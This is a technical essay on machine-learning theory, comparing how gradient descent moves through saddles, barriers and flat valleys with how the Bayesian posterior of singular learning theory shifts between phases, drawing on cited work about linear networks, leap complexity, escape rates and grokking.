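While the product a is small, it grows roughly as e^(2st), but even a tenfold increase from 0.0001 to 0.001 hardly changes the loss. It reaches half its final value at t ≈ (1/(2s))·ln(s/a₀), where a₀ is its starting value. If all modes start equally small, the network therefore learns the strongest first, and the loss falls in steps.

Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also closely matched simulations that started from small random weights, in which the modes do interact. A network with tanh units, whose output flattens out for large inputs, learned the same task in much the same way, though Saxe and colleagues caution that this probably depends on the task. In the linear network, every critical point other than the global minimum is a saddle, so a run can always leave a plateau by going downhill.

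### The same two modes in the posterior and in training

The posterior for this model can be calculated too. Suppose the labels have noise of variance 1, the weights have a Gaussian prior with variance σ², and the dataset reflects the true correlations exactly. For one mode, minus the log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

(n/2)·(s − uv)² + (u² + v²)/(2σ²)

Near the origin, along the line u = v, the first term falls by about nsu² and the second rises by u²/σ². The posterior's peak therefore stays at the origin until n = 1/(sσ²). For larger n, the peak moves to uv = s − 1/(nσ²).

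Take two modes with strengths 2 and 0.5, and let σ² = 0.01.

| Mode | Peak leaves the origin | Half learned if both start at 10⁻⁴ | Half learned if the strong mode starts at 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | n = 50 | t ≈ 2.5 | t ≈ 9.4 |
| s = 0.5 | n = 200 | t ≈ 8.5 | t ≈ 8.5 |

With equal starting products, the order is the same in training as in the posterior, although gradient flow has no noise and crosses no barrier. The orders match because the loss has curvature −s at the origin in the direction u = v, which determines both how fast gradient flow leaves the saddle and how much data it takes to outweigh the prior.

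The last column shows that the order can also differ. If the strong mode starts at 10⁻¹⁶, gradient flow learns it after the weak one, while the posterior stays the same. Such a large difference in starting values is contrived, but a much smaller one is enough when the modes have similar strengths. With strengths of 1.1 and 1, and the weaker mode starting at 10⁻⁴, the order reverses if the stronger mode's starting product is 2.3 times smaller. Random starting weights in a small network can easily differ by that much. The posterior's peak leaves the origin at n = 91 for the stronger mode and n = 100 for the weaker one, whatever the starting weights.

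These sample sizes apply to the posterior's peak, not its whole mass. The free energy also depends on the volume of parameters around a solution, which could shift the transition considerably in a network with many hidden units. The example therefore shows that training and the posterior's peak can follow the same order for a reason unrelated to sampling, but it does not test Watanabe's formula.

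### Sequences of saddles in deeper and nonlinear networks

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, extended the analysis to any number of layers. They proved that, as the size of the random starting weights shrinks to zero, gradient flow travels from the saddle at the origin to a second saddle, where every weight matrix has rank one and the network has learned a single mode. The proof requires one mode to be stronger than all others. For networks with more than three weight matrices, it guarantees only that gradient flow takes this path with probability at least one half.

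They conjecture that the run continues through saddles of rank two, three and so on until it reaches a global minimum. In one simulation, they trained a network with four weight matrices to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three. The loss had three plateaus, one for each saddle the run visited.

For deep ReLU networks, the proven results also cover only the first escape. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) showed in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* that along the fastest way out of the origin, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This is a mild preference for low rank, since the guaranteed factor is only 2 at layer 16. Bantzis and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that training then visits a sequence of saddles of increasing rank.

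Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a more general explanation, which covers fully connected and convolutional networks as well as the attention layers of transformers. It has three parts:

1. Critical points of a narrow network remain critical points in a wider one. For example, one can add a ReLU unit whose weights are all zero. The network's output stays the same, and the new unit receives no gradient. A point that was the best a narrow network could do is then typically a saddle, because the extra unit makes it possible to lower the loss.
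2. Some sets of weights trap gradient flow. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and therefore stay identical. On such a set, a wide network behaves like a narrower one.
3. Small starting weights can steer a run close to these sets. The run leaves a saddle where the network effectively has h units, behaves for a while like a network with h + 1 units, and approaches the best solution available to that narrower network, which is the next saddle.

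Zhang and colleagues define complexity as the number of effective units, which can be the rank of a linear network, the number of kinks in a ReLU network's function, or the number of attention heads in use. Chen and colleagues had objected that work on linear networks generally defined complexity ad hoc, and suggested that the free energy might provide a common theory. Zhang and colleagues' definition covers several architectures without using a posterior.

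The third part of the explanation is less general than the other two. Zhang and colleagues analyse it only for two-layer networks and partly with heuristic arguments. They find two mechanisms. In linear networks, all units grow fastest in the direction of the strongest mode. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer, the head with the largest starting weights outgrows the others. Weights that follow the equation dx/dt = x² behave similarly. One that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 at t = 49, when one that starts at 0.01 has reached only about 0.02.

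Simulations by Zhang and colleagues confirmed two predictions that follow from this difference. Adding units shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention but had little effect in linear networks. When all modes were equally strong, the linear network learned them together after a single plateau, but the attention layer still learned in stages.

The attention result could help separate the saddle account from the Bayesian one. If equally strong modes contribute to the loss independently, they all have the same critical sample size by symmetry. The posterior should then acquire them together, whereas training acquires them one by one because the heads happen to start at different sizes. The intermediate stages of training would never have the most posterior mass. Sampling the posterior of an attention layer with equally strong modes would test this.

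### Leap complexity

How long a plateau lasts can depend on how the parts of a task build on one another. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, studied functions of d inputs that depend on only a few of them. In one version of the problem, each input is +1 or −1. Compare these two target functions:

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄

The network does not know which of its d inputs are z₁ to z₄. In the first function, it can find z₁ from the first term, then z₂ with the help of z₁, and so on. In the second function, no smaller set of inputs gives any information about the answer, so the network has to find all four at once. Abbe and colleagues define the leap as the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are in the order that makes this number smallest. The first function has leap 1 and the second has leap 4.

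They conjecture that SGD needs about d steps for a function of leap 1 or 2 and d^(k−1) steps for a larger leap k, ignoring logarithmic factors. The product of four inputs gives a newly initialised network a gradient signal of order d^(−3/2), so learning it takes about d³ steps. Adding the term z₁z₂ makes the target more complicated but cuts this to about d steps.

Their experiments follow the same pattern. With d = 100 and a target whose terms contain 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, the network found these inputs group by group, with plateaus between the drops in error. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a modified form of SGD that trains the layers one after the other. The proof of the saddle-to-saddle pattern applies only when later leaps are larger than earlier ones.

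Every SGD step in this theory uses a new example, so n and t grow together. For d = 100, SGD needs on the order of a million examples to learn a product of four inputs. A Bayesian learner who knew that the target had this form, and saw labels without noise, would need far fewer. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four inputs, and each example would rule out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong choice remained would be below 1%.

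A neural network's posterior covers many more functions than these products, so it would need more data than this idealised learner. But SGD is delayed here mainly because its gradient barely responds to the information in the examples. Abbe and colleagues note that the two targets above have similar statistical complexity but very different computational complexity. A critical sample size calculated from loss and λ does not account for computational difficulty.

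Chen and colleagues cite the same work in support of their own account because the network moves from simple solutions to complex ones. The order of the stages fits both views, but the length of each stage is harder to explain with a posterior.

### How the starting weights affect the stages

The same network can also learn the same data without plateaus. Jacot and colleagues initialized a linear network of width w with weights of variance w^(−γ). When γ is above 1, a wide network starts close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. When γ is below 1, it starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, the loss falls exponentially, and training is not biased toward low-rank solutions. If the prior stays fixed, the posterior is the same in both cases.

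Training can go through stages without starting near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation. The loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus, because the run began near one of the sets on which a wide network behaves like a narrow one. Starting with small weights does not always lead to such stages either. Networks with tanh units also develop rank-one weights early in training, but these weights do not make the network behave like a narrower one, and Zhang and colleagues expect that such a network generally does not move from saddle to saddle.

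A defender of the Bayesian account could use the distribution of starting weights as the prior. The posterior would then also change with the scale of the weights. In the example with two modes, a smaller σ² raises the critical sample sizes, just as smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus. But dividing σ² by 100 multiplies each critical sample size by 100, while dividing the starting products by 100 delays the strong mode by only 1.2 units of time and the weak one by 4.6. Moreover, the prior describes the whole distribution of starting weights, but the order of learning in a particular run depends on the weights drawn for that run.

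Noise may weaken this dependence. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that random batches and finite steps can erase or rearrange structure inherited from the starting weights, while training that resembles gradient flow may preserve it. It therefore suggests that arguments based on the starting weights apply best to training with small steps and large batches.

### Whether a saddle can be a phase

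The main objection to the Bayesian reading is that its free energy formula relies on an assumption that fails at saddle points. When Chen and colleagues apply the formula to a region of parameter space, they assume that a point inside the region minimises the loss there. A saddle point cannot be that minimum, because points arbitrarily close to it have lower loss.

In the example with s = 2, within the square around the origin where u and v lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the loss is lowest at the two corners where uv = 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the likelihood at these corners is about 460 million times the likelihood at the origin. As n grows, the weight inside any fixed square, however small, moves away from the saddle to the edge, so the formula would describe the edge. A local minimum with a high loss also loses its share of the whole posterior, but the weight that remains in its region stays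 concentrated around it.

One reply is that transitions happen at finite n, where a saddle can still have substantial posterior weight. Chen and colleagues checked this by sampling, and found that most samples in each of their regions lay close to the corresponding polygon at the relevant sample sizes. But they did not define separate regions for the 4-gons with large negative biases, which they expected to matter only at very small n. Six of the eight transitions they observed in training involve at least one of these 4-gons.

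An argument that relies on finite n also uses a large-sample formula where it may be inaccurate. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the formula holds once n is large enough, but argues that in networks with many parameters its errors at realistic sample sizes can be very large, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters.

A better reply uses the prior, which in the example keeps the posterior's peak at the origin up to n = 50, even though the origin is a saddle of the loss. With a third layer, the origin remains a local peak of the posterior at every n, because the loss ½(s − uvw)² falls only as the cube of the weights near the origin, while the prior's penalty grows as their square. For s = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the highest peak jumps at n = 100 from the origin to a point where the product of the weights is 1. This is an abrupt transition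 between two peaks of the posterior, but gradient flow still leaves the origin without the loss increasing.

This makes the saddle a legitimate phase at finite n, but it depends on the prior. With two layers and σ² = 1, the peak would leave the origin at n = 0.5 for the strong mode and n = 2 for the weak one, so there would be hardly any transition to observe. Anyone who claims that training has a Bayesian antecedent of this kind therefore has to justify the choice of prior.

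One can also choose a region in which the saddle has the lowest loss, such as the region where uv is zero or negative in the two-layer example. The area within ε of the minimum loss in this region shrinks as ε·log(1/ε), so λ = 1, compared with 1/2 around the learned solutions, where uv = s. Learning the mode would therefore lower both the loss and λ, and with equal constants there would be no Bayesian transition. The saddle also lies on the boundary of this region, while Chen and colleagues require the minimum to lie in the interior.

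### Criticism of applying posterior results to SGD

Murfet acknowledged to Filan that expecting SGD to show the qualitative changes of the posterior is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". He treats it as a prediction that one can make by assuming some similarity between SGD and Bayesian learning, and then test on real networks.

A wider dispute followed *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), in which Skalse doubted the theory's significance, particularly as an explanation of why networks do well on new data. One comment there in the theory's defence mentions an argument about test error that assumes "some relation between the Bayesian posterior and SGD". Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that Skalse's proposed alternative is closer to how people do deep learning in practice. But he argued that it also belongs to the study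 of singular models, and that researchers could still relate it to quantities such as λ. His reply broadens what counts as singular learning theory but does not provide the missing link to SGD.

Some of the evidence for a link between SGD and the posterior comes from comparisons of trained networks with estimated posteriors, like those of Mingard and colleagues. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites a 2018 comparison in which an estimated posterior correlated well with how often SGD found each function. These results concern the functions that networks compute at the end of training, so they do not answer an objection about the earlier stages.

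Animals learning a task often seem to try one strategy after another, as if weighing hypotheses. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, point out that networks trained by gradient descent also show such stages, although nothing in the training represents a strategy. The apparent strategies correspond to saddle points, so the appearance of weighing hypotheses doesn't settle whether the stages need a posterior.

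The saddle account is also incomplete, because it explains little about what changes when the dataset grows. In the example with two modes, gradient flow eventually learns both whether n is 20 or 2,000. But *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) found that the features a trained network relies on depend on the amount of data. The paper compared networks with an ideal compressor, which minimises the total length of a description of the rule and a description of the data given that rule. As the training set grew on a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features along the same path as the compressor. This shift is close to the trade-off between complexity and misfit in the free energy, and a theory of how a run leaves saddles on a fixed dataset does not predict the shift.

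## When the preferred phase lies behind a barrier

When the posterior shifts to a new phase, an SGD run can follow it only by moving through the parameters between the old phase and the new one. The difficulty of this depends on what happens to the old phase at the transition.

In a continuous transition, the old phase loses its stability. The landscape around it flattens and then slopes away, and the new phase starts next to the old one, so a run can reach it by going downhill. In a first-order transition, the new phase becomes preferred while it is some distance from the old one, which is still a local minimum. A run in the old phase therefore has to climb before it can descend. Continuous transitions also give some warning, because a noisy run wanders more widely as the landscape flattens. A first-order transition may come without this warning, because the landscape near the old phase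 need not change beforehand.

### A barrier that comes from the prior

The linear networks of the previous section show both kinds. With a mode of strength 2 and a prior variance of 0.01, the two-layer network has a continuous transition at n = 50, and the three-layer network has a first-order one at n = 100. On the line where all three weights equal u, minus the log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

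(n/2)·(2 − u³)² + 150u²

The barrier is this function's maximum between the two peaks. The last column gives e raised to the barrier's height, which is roughly the factor by which the barrier slows a sampler that starts at the origin.

| n | Barrier at u | Height above the origin | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 13.5 | 720,000 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

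The posterior switches at n = 100, but a sampler with limited time would switch somewhat later. Gradient descent on the loss alone meets no barrier at any n. With the same architecture and data, adding weight decay that acts as the prior creates a barrier. Descent without noise then gets stuck at the origin if it starts with equal weights below 0.54 (at n = 100) or below 0.05 (at n = 1,000).

### Kramers' escape time

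A barrier in the loss itself behaves differently as data accumulate. Hendrik Kramers calculated in 1940 how long a particle with random thermal motion takes to leave a valley. In Langevin dynamics at temperature T, the density at the top of a barrier of height ΔL is lower than at the bottom of the valley by a factor of exp(−ΔL/T). Particles can only leave over the top, so they leave at a rate proportional to that factor. With one parameter, the average waiting time is

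τ ≈ 2π/√(h_min·|h_top|) · exp(ΔL/T)

where h_min and h_top are the curvatures at the bottom and at the top.

With a barrier of 0.05 and curvatures of 1 and −1, the exponential factor at T = 0.01 is about 150 and the wait is 930 units of time, or 93,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. At T = 0.002, the factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰ and the wait is 4.5 × 10¹³ steps. On the average loss, a temperature of 1/n gives the ordinary posterior, so these temperatures correspond to 100 and 500 examples. In the invented two-phase example from the first section, the preferred phase changed at about 1,042 examples. If a barrier of 0.05 stood between the phases, the factor there would be about 4 × 10²². Langevin dynamics would eventually reproduce that transition, but only after far more steps than anyone could run.

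With many parameters, the factor in front of the exponential contains the determinants of the curvature matrices at the minimum and at the pass. A degenerate direction at the minimum makes the determinant there zero, so this factor is unreliable for neural networks, though the exponential does not have this problem.

### Escape under the noise of SGD

Kramers' formula requires noise of equal strength everywhere. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) instead uses noise with covariance H/b, where H is the curvature matrix of the loss and b is the batch size. This is a good approximation near a minimum if the network's predicted probabilities fit the data well. In a small trained MNIST network, the paper reports a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the noise covariance matrix and those of H.

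Under this assumption, a direction with curvature h has its own temperature, ηh/(2b), so steeper valleys are hotter. The waiting time becomes

τ ≈ (2π/|h_top|) · exp[(2bΔL/η)·(s/h_min + (1−s)/|h_top|)]

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. For example, let η/b = 0.01, ΔL = 0.05, s = 1/2 and h_top = −1. The exponential factor is then about 22,000 for a valley of curvature 1 and 1,800 for a valley of curvature 2. With equal noise everywhere, doubling the curvature would shorten the wait only by a factor of √2.

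This changes which phase SGD prefers in the long run. If a single pass connects two valleys, the share of time a run spends in each is proportional to that valley's waiting time. If the two valleys above have the same loss, SGD spends 92% of its time in the flatter one, and raising the barrier to 0.1 increases this to 99.3%. A posterior with a flat prior gives the flatter valley 59% of its probability at any barrier height. So even with unlimited time, SGD's preferred phase could change at a different sample size from the posterior's.

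Xie and colleagues also assume that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and the pass, that the noise is weak, and that a run equilibrates inside a valley before it leaves. They tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks trained on four datasets, with 100 escapes per setting. As predicted, the logarithm of the escape rate varied linearly with the batch size, with one over the learning rate and with one over the sharpness. They did not set out to test how the escape rate depends on the height of the barrier.

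Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, dispute exactly this dependence. With squared error, the gradient for one example is the error on that example times the gradient of the output. When the errors shrink, the noise shrinks too. Mori and colleagues approximate its covariance as 2L(w)·H/b, so that it is proportional to the loss. They then rescale time so that it runs faster where the loss is higher. In the new time, the noise has constant strength and the run descends the logarithm of the loss. The escape rate is therefore a power of the ratio of two losses:

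escape rate ∝ [L(top)/L(min)]^−(b/(ηh) + 1 − k/2)

Here h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path and k is the number of strongly curved directions. If the exponent is −10, climbing from a loss of 0.05 to 0.10 slows a run by a factor of about 1,000, while climbing from 0.01 to 0.06 slows it by a factor of 60 million. Kramers' formula gives the same slowdown for both, because each climb is 0.05. A minimum with zero training loss has no batch noise, so SGD can never leave it, whereas an exponential formula gives a positive escape rate.

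If the remaining directions are exactly flat, the term k/2 is the local learning coefficient λ of singular learning theory, and SGD leaves phases with a larger λ sooner. The posterior also penalises a larger λ, but its penalty depends on the number of examples, while in Mori and colleagues' result it depends on the ratio of losses.

Their derivation assumes that the size of an example's error is unrelated to the gradient of the output on that example, and that SGD moves only in the k strongly curved directions. In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training. To test the escape rate, they timed how long the loss took to rise past various thresholds in a linear regression and in a network with ten hidden units. The times followed a power law, and for the network the exponent matched the theory with k = 9, whereas the curvatures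 had suggested about 10. But the regression has only one valley, and Mori and colleagues could not tell when a run in the network crossed a barrier, so the experiments confirmed how SGD climbs the side of a valley but not how it leaves one.

The tests by Xie and colleagues cannot settle the disagreement, because b/(ηh) also appears in Mori and colleagues' exponent, so either formula would give the same straight lines. A simulation with two parameters in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) favours noise that depends on the loss. In 100 runs of 500 steps, such noise could match SGD's escape rate, and constant noise could not. However, the strength of the dependence was adjustable, and increasing it produced more escapes.

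Both formulas assume Gaussian noise. Simsekli and colleagues argued in 2019 that gradient noise has heavy tails, with very large kicks far more common than under a Gaussian. Nguyen and colleagues analysed escape times under such noise the same year. Suppose the chance of a kick longer than r falls as r^(−1.5). A run can then leave a valley in a single jump, so the waiting time grows as the distance to the edge to the power 1.5. Doubling the distance multiplies the wait by 2.8, and the height of the barrier hardly matters. If this were typical of SGD, first-order transitions would be much less of an obstacle.

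Xie and colleagues object that Simsekli and colleagues pooled the noise of all parameters as if it came from one distribution. A mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians can look heavy-tailed even though none of its components is. When Xie and colleagues compared the noise across batches instead, it looked Gaussian for batches of more than 16 examples. I find this objection convincing for ordinary batch sizes, but they leave open what happens with batches of about one example.

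Large networks may have fewer barriers than these theories suggest. Draxler and colleagues, cited by Xie and colleagues, found in 2018 that nearly flat paths of low loss connect the minima of deep networks. But if the noise is proportional to the curvature, it vanishes along a flat path, and SGD would hardly drift along that path. In that case, the absence of a barrier is not enough to make a training run change phase.

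### When the data suffice but fast algorithms fail

Barriers can also stop algorithms other than SGD. Statisticians and physicists call it a hard phase when the data determine the right answer but no known fast algorithm finds it. A classic example is a perceptron with N weights, each +1 or −1. A teacher with hidden weights labels random Gaussian inputs by the sign of their weighted sum, and a student has to recover the weights from the labels.

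Counting the wrong candidates that fit every example shows roughly when this becomes possible. If a candidate's weights have overlap R with the teacher's (R = 1 for identical weights, 0 for unrelated ones), the two disagree on a random input with probability arccos(R)/π, so the candidate fits all αN examples with probability (1 − arccos(R)/π)^(αN). About exp(N·H) candidates have this overlap, where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + R)/2. For large N, the expected number of wrong candidates that fit every example goes to zero at every overlap once α exceeds about 1.45. The hardest candidates to rule out have an overlap of about 0.7. Above 1.45 examples per weight, the posterior therefore almost certainly puts all its probability on the teacher. This is an upper limit, and the actual transition comes somewhat earlier.

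The teacher is still hard to find. With 100 weights there are about 10³⁰ candidates, and a candidate with one wrong weight still misclassifies 6% of inputs, or about nine of 145 training examples. The solution is like a narrow hole in a landscape, hard to detect from a distance. Just beyond the posterior's transition, the known fast algorithms settle on weights that only partly resemble the teacher's, and they need more examples per weight to find the teacher.

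The product of four inputs from the previous section is a milder case. SGD needs far more examples to learn it than an ideal learner does, but a computer can find it by checking every possible product. A hard phase is an obstacle for every known fast method, not just SGD. If SGD reproduced every posterior transition within a practical number of steps, it would also solve problems in hard phases. So SGD cannot follow the posterior on all learning problems unless it is much more powerful than anyone has found.

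### Copy heads in attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers. At each position in a text, an attention layer computes a weighted average of information from other positions. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) calculated the posterior for a single attention layer that has to output the preceding token at every position. A layer that does this is called a copy head, and it is the first half of an induction head, a circuit that language models use to continue patterns from earlier in a text.

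They integrate over the weights and describe the result with two numbers, the strength of uniform attention to all positions and the strength of attention to the preceding position. The type of transition depends on whether the layer uses softmax or linear attention. In softmax attention, which most transformers use, the attention weights are positive and add up to one. For sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five, the posterior of the softmax layer undergoes a first-order transition at about 300 training sequences, jumping from uniform attention to copying. Linear attention omits the normalisation. Its posterior undergoes a continuous transition from no attention to uniform attention, at 23 sequences according to the formula and at about 100 according to the paper's account of the experiments. It then shifts gradually towards copying, without a second transition.

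Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences, first with Adam and then with SGLD. The attention patterns and losses closely followed the predicted peak of the posterior, including the jump at 300 sequences. This is the best evidence so far that trained networks can change phase at a sample size calculated from the posterior alone.

The comparison provides little evidence about SGD's noise, however, because the batch size was 1,000 and no dataset had more than 800 sequences, so every step could use the whole dataset. With linear attention, the Adam runs also fell into two groups, and Lavie and colleagues kept only the group with the lower loss. They selected runs by loss rather than by attention patterns, so they did not choose runs for agreeing with the theory. But excluding the other group leaves out information about how often training gets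 stuck, which is the main question here.

Their reason for the selection is that the limits of zero noise and infinite time may not commute. The theory describes the posterior as its noise goes to zero. Letting a noisy run continue forever and then lowering the noise leaves it at the global minimum, because even faint noise eventually carries it over every barrier. If the noise is removed first, the run stays in whichever local minimum it reached, however long it continues. By Kramers' formula, a run of duration t can cross a barrier of height ΔL only if the temperature T is at least about ΔL/log t, which is 0.0036 for a barrier of 0.05 and a million units of time. Halving the temperature squares the required time.

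Surprisingly, the runs that got stuck used linear attention. With softmax attention, which has the first-order transition, every Adam run reached the global minimum. A first-order transition traps only runs that enter the old phase, and a landscape with a continuous transition can contain other local minima.

The short sequences may also have helped. In the softmax formula of Lavie and colleagues, the posterior switches at a number of training sequences proportional to ℓ·(log ℓ)², where ℓ is the sequence length. Setting the slope and curvature of the same formula to zero shows that uniform attention remains a local minimum up to a number proportional to ℓ². To leading order, the second number is ℓ/(e·(log ℓ)²) times the first. For 25 tokens this ratio is about 0.9, so the approximation is too crude to resolve the range in which a run could get stuck, and the range is probably narrow. For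 1,000 tokens the ratio is nearly 8. Repeating the experiment with long sequences would be a much stricter test of whether training follows the posterior.

### Grokking as a change of phase

Grokking, the late and sudden improvement on new data, looks like an escape over a barrier. In 2023, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel described grokking in two-layer networks as a first-order phase transition. Their theory describes the posterior, which Langevin training reaches if it equilibrates. It can explain why memorising and generalising solutions are separate phases, but explaining the length of the delay in an SGD run would also require an escape rate.

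A rough argument shows why the posterior should switch from memorising to a general rule as the dataset grows. In addition modulo 53, the answer is one of 53 numbers, so memorising an example takes about log 53, or 4, nats of information. The information needed to memorise the whole dataset therefore grows in proportion to its size, while the information needed to specify the rule stays the same, so beyond some sample size the rule takes less.

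In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) keep the dataset fixed and ask two separate questions: which of two solutions with nearly zero training loss the posterior prefers, and when training moves from one to the other. They answer the first by determining which solution has the smaller λ. For the second they offer measurements but no theory, and they acknowledge that they do not analyze SGD's dynamics directly.

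They derive formulas for λ in two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, a memorising solution has a λ of at most pK/2, and a generalising one has a λ of K(3p − 1)/2. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are 27,136 and 80,896. By these formulas, the generalising solution's λ is at least about three times as large, although Cullen and colleagues argue that grokking leads to a lower λ. Part of the discrepancy arises because the memorising formula keeps the first layer fixed, which leaves out most of the network's parameters. The generalising formula gives a reference value, which drops if the network uses fewer distinct hidden units. The two formulas do not establish which solution the posterior prefers.

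The measurements provide better support. In networks of this size, averaged over 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak during the delay and then fell as accuracy on new data improved, even though the estimate uses only training data. A measure of total curvature peaked at about the same time but later rose again while λ kept falling. Sharpness and λ can therefore move in opposite directions, which matters because the escape times in Xie and colleagues' work depend on sharpness.

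None of this shows that a run crosses a barrier when it groks. Cullen and colleagues do not measure a barrier, and there may be too little noise to cross one. They train with squared error, so a network that has memorised its data has almost no loss and, by Mori and colleagues' argument, almost no batch noise. But weight decay still acts on the parameters, and it could move them gradually through a region of low loss until the network generalises. Measuring the loss along the path of a run, and repeating the run with different batch sizes, would help to distinguish a slow drift from an escape over a barrier.

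### Posterior samplers meet the same barriers

A sampler also needs time to cross a barrier, and at T = 1/n that time grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. In the toy model of superposition, most chains at 4,000 examples stayed in the region where they started. If SGD and a sampler start in the same valley and neither leaves it, their results will agree whatever the full posterior looks like.

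The copy-head experiments have a version of this problem. Lavie and colleagues started SGLD from the points Adam had reached. They correctly note that SGLD's steady state does not depend on its starting point, but the result of a finite run may. Agreement between Adam and SGLD is therefore weaker evidence than either's agreement with the calculated posterior.

Disagreement between SGD and the posterior samples can also mislead. In the toy model, the samples showed the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon and SGD did not. But the chains started from random parameters, so they could have reached the 6-gon without passing through the 5-gon, and the SGD runs started from different points. A fairer comparison would start both methods in each of the two phases. If the chains stay where they start, the proportion of chains in each phase is not evidence about the posterior, and one has to calculate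 the free energy of each phase separately.

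## How gradient noise moves SGD along flat valleys of the loss

An SGD run can fail to follow the posterior even when no barrier blocks it. The best parameters of a network often form a connected valley. The loss is the same everywhere on the valley floor, but the local learning coefficient λ varies. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the points with the smallest λ. The gradient of the average loss is zero along the floor, so SGD needs noise to reach those points. Whether it reaches them depends on the direction of the noise and how its strength changes along the valley.

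### The direction of the noise in a simple model

Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, uses models in which one can calculate the noise exactly. The prediction is f(x) = Q(w)·x, where x is a standard Gaussian number and Q is a polynomial in the parameters. The label y is pure Gaussian noise with variance 1, so the best prediction is zero and the population loss is ½Q(w)² plus a constant. The gradient for a single example is

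(x²Q − xy)·∇Q

Since x² has mean 1 and x⁴ has mean 3, the bracket has mean Q and variance 1 + 2Q². The covariance of single-example gradients is therefore

C(w) = (1 + 2Q²)·∇Q∇Qᵀ

and a batch of b examples divides it by b. The curvature matrix of the loss is H = ∇Q∇Qᵀ + Q∇²Q. On the valley floor Q is zero, so C and H are the same matrix.

All the noise acts along ∇Q, which on the floor points straight across the valley, so no noise acts along the valley. There is no noise at points where ∇Q is zero. The 1 in the formula comes from the random labels. If the model could fit every label exactly, this term would be missing and the noise would vanish on the whole floor.

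In any network, if a change of parameters leaves the prediction on every example the same, as rescaling a ReLU unit does, then every example's gradient in that direction is zero, and so is the gradient noise.

### Isotropic noise and the pull towards singular points

Isotropic noise, as in SGLD and the porous-medium theory of *Almost Bayesian*, is easier to analyse. Martin Larsson studies this case in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, with the equation

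dX = −β∇V(X)·dt + √2·dB

Here V is a loss whose minimum is zero, B is Brownian motion and β is the inverse temperature. The process starts in the set where V = 0 and stays close to that set because β is large.

His main example is V = x₁^(2k₁)·x₂^(2k₂), which is zero on both axes. Suppose the process starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. Steep walls confine x₂ to a narrow range, in which it fluctuates quickly while x₁ changes slowly. At any given x₁, the fast variable x₂ settles into a density proportional to exp(−βV), and the average of βV under this density is 1/(2k₂), whatever x₁ is. The force on x₁ is −β·∂V/∂x₁, which equals −2k₁·βV/x₁. With βV replaced by its average, the slow variable follows

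dx₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂)·(1/x₁)·dt + √2·dB

The loss is flat along the axis, but beside it the loss slopes slightly down towards the origin, where the valley is wider. Because the fluctuations of x₂ keep moving SGD off the axis, SGD drifts steadily towards the origin.

The equation describes a Bessel process of dimension 1 − k₁/k₂. In two or three dimensions, a Bessel process is the distance of a Brownian particle from the origin, but the equation is also defined for fractional and negative dimensions. Below dimension 2 the process reaches zero, and at dimension zero or below it stays there.

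For example, when k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, V = x₁⁴x₂², and λ is 1/2 on the x₁-axis and 1/4 on the x₂-axis. The dimension along the x₁-axis is −1, and the average of x₁² falls by 2 per unit of time, so a process that starts at distance 1 reaches the origin after half a unit on average. The origin belongs to the x₂-axis. The process then moves along that axis, with dimension 1/2, and never returns to the x₁-axis, which is less singular. If k₁ = k₂, the dimension is zero, and the process stops at the origin. All points then have the same λ, but the origin has multiplicity 2 and the others have multiplicity 1.

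Larsson's general theorem covers any real-analytic V. He groups the zero-loss points by λ and m, and considers the integral of ∇f·∇g·exp(−βV) for smooth functions f and g, a Dirichlet form that encodes how the process moves. He proves that β^λ·(log β)^(1−m) times this integral converges to a similar integral over one group, provided that f and g vanish near more singular groups and their gradients point along the group. The limit defines a continuous random process on the group. Within the region he considers, the process can leave its group only by reaching a more singular one. This suggests that isotropic noise moves a training run through increasingly singular groups, down to the most singular one it can reach without leaving the zero set.

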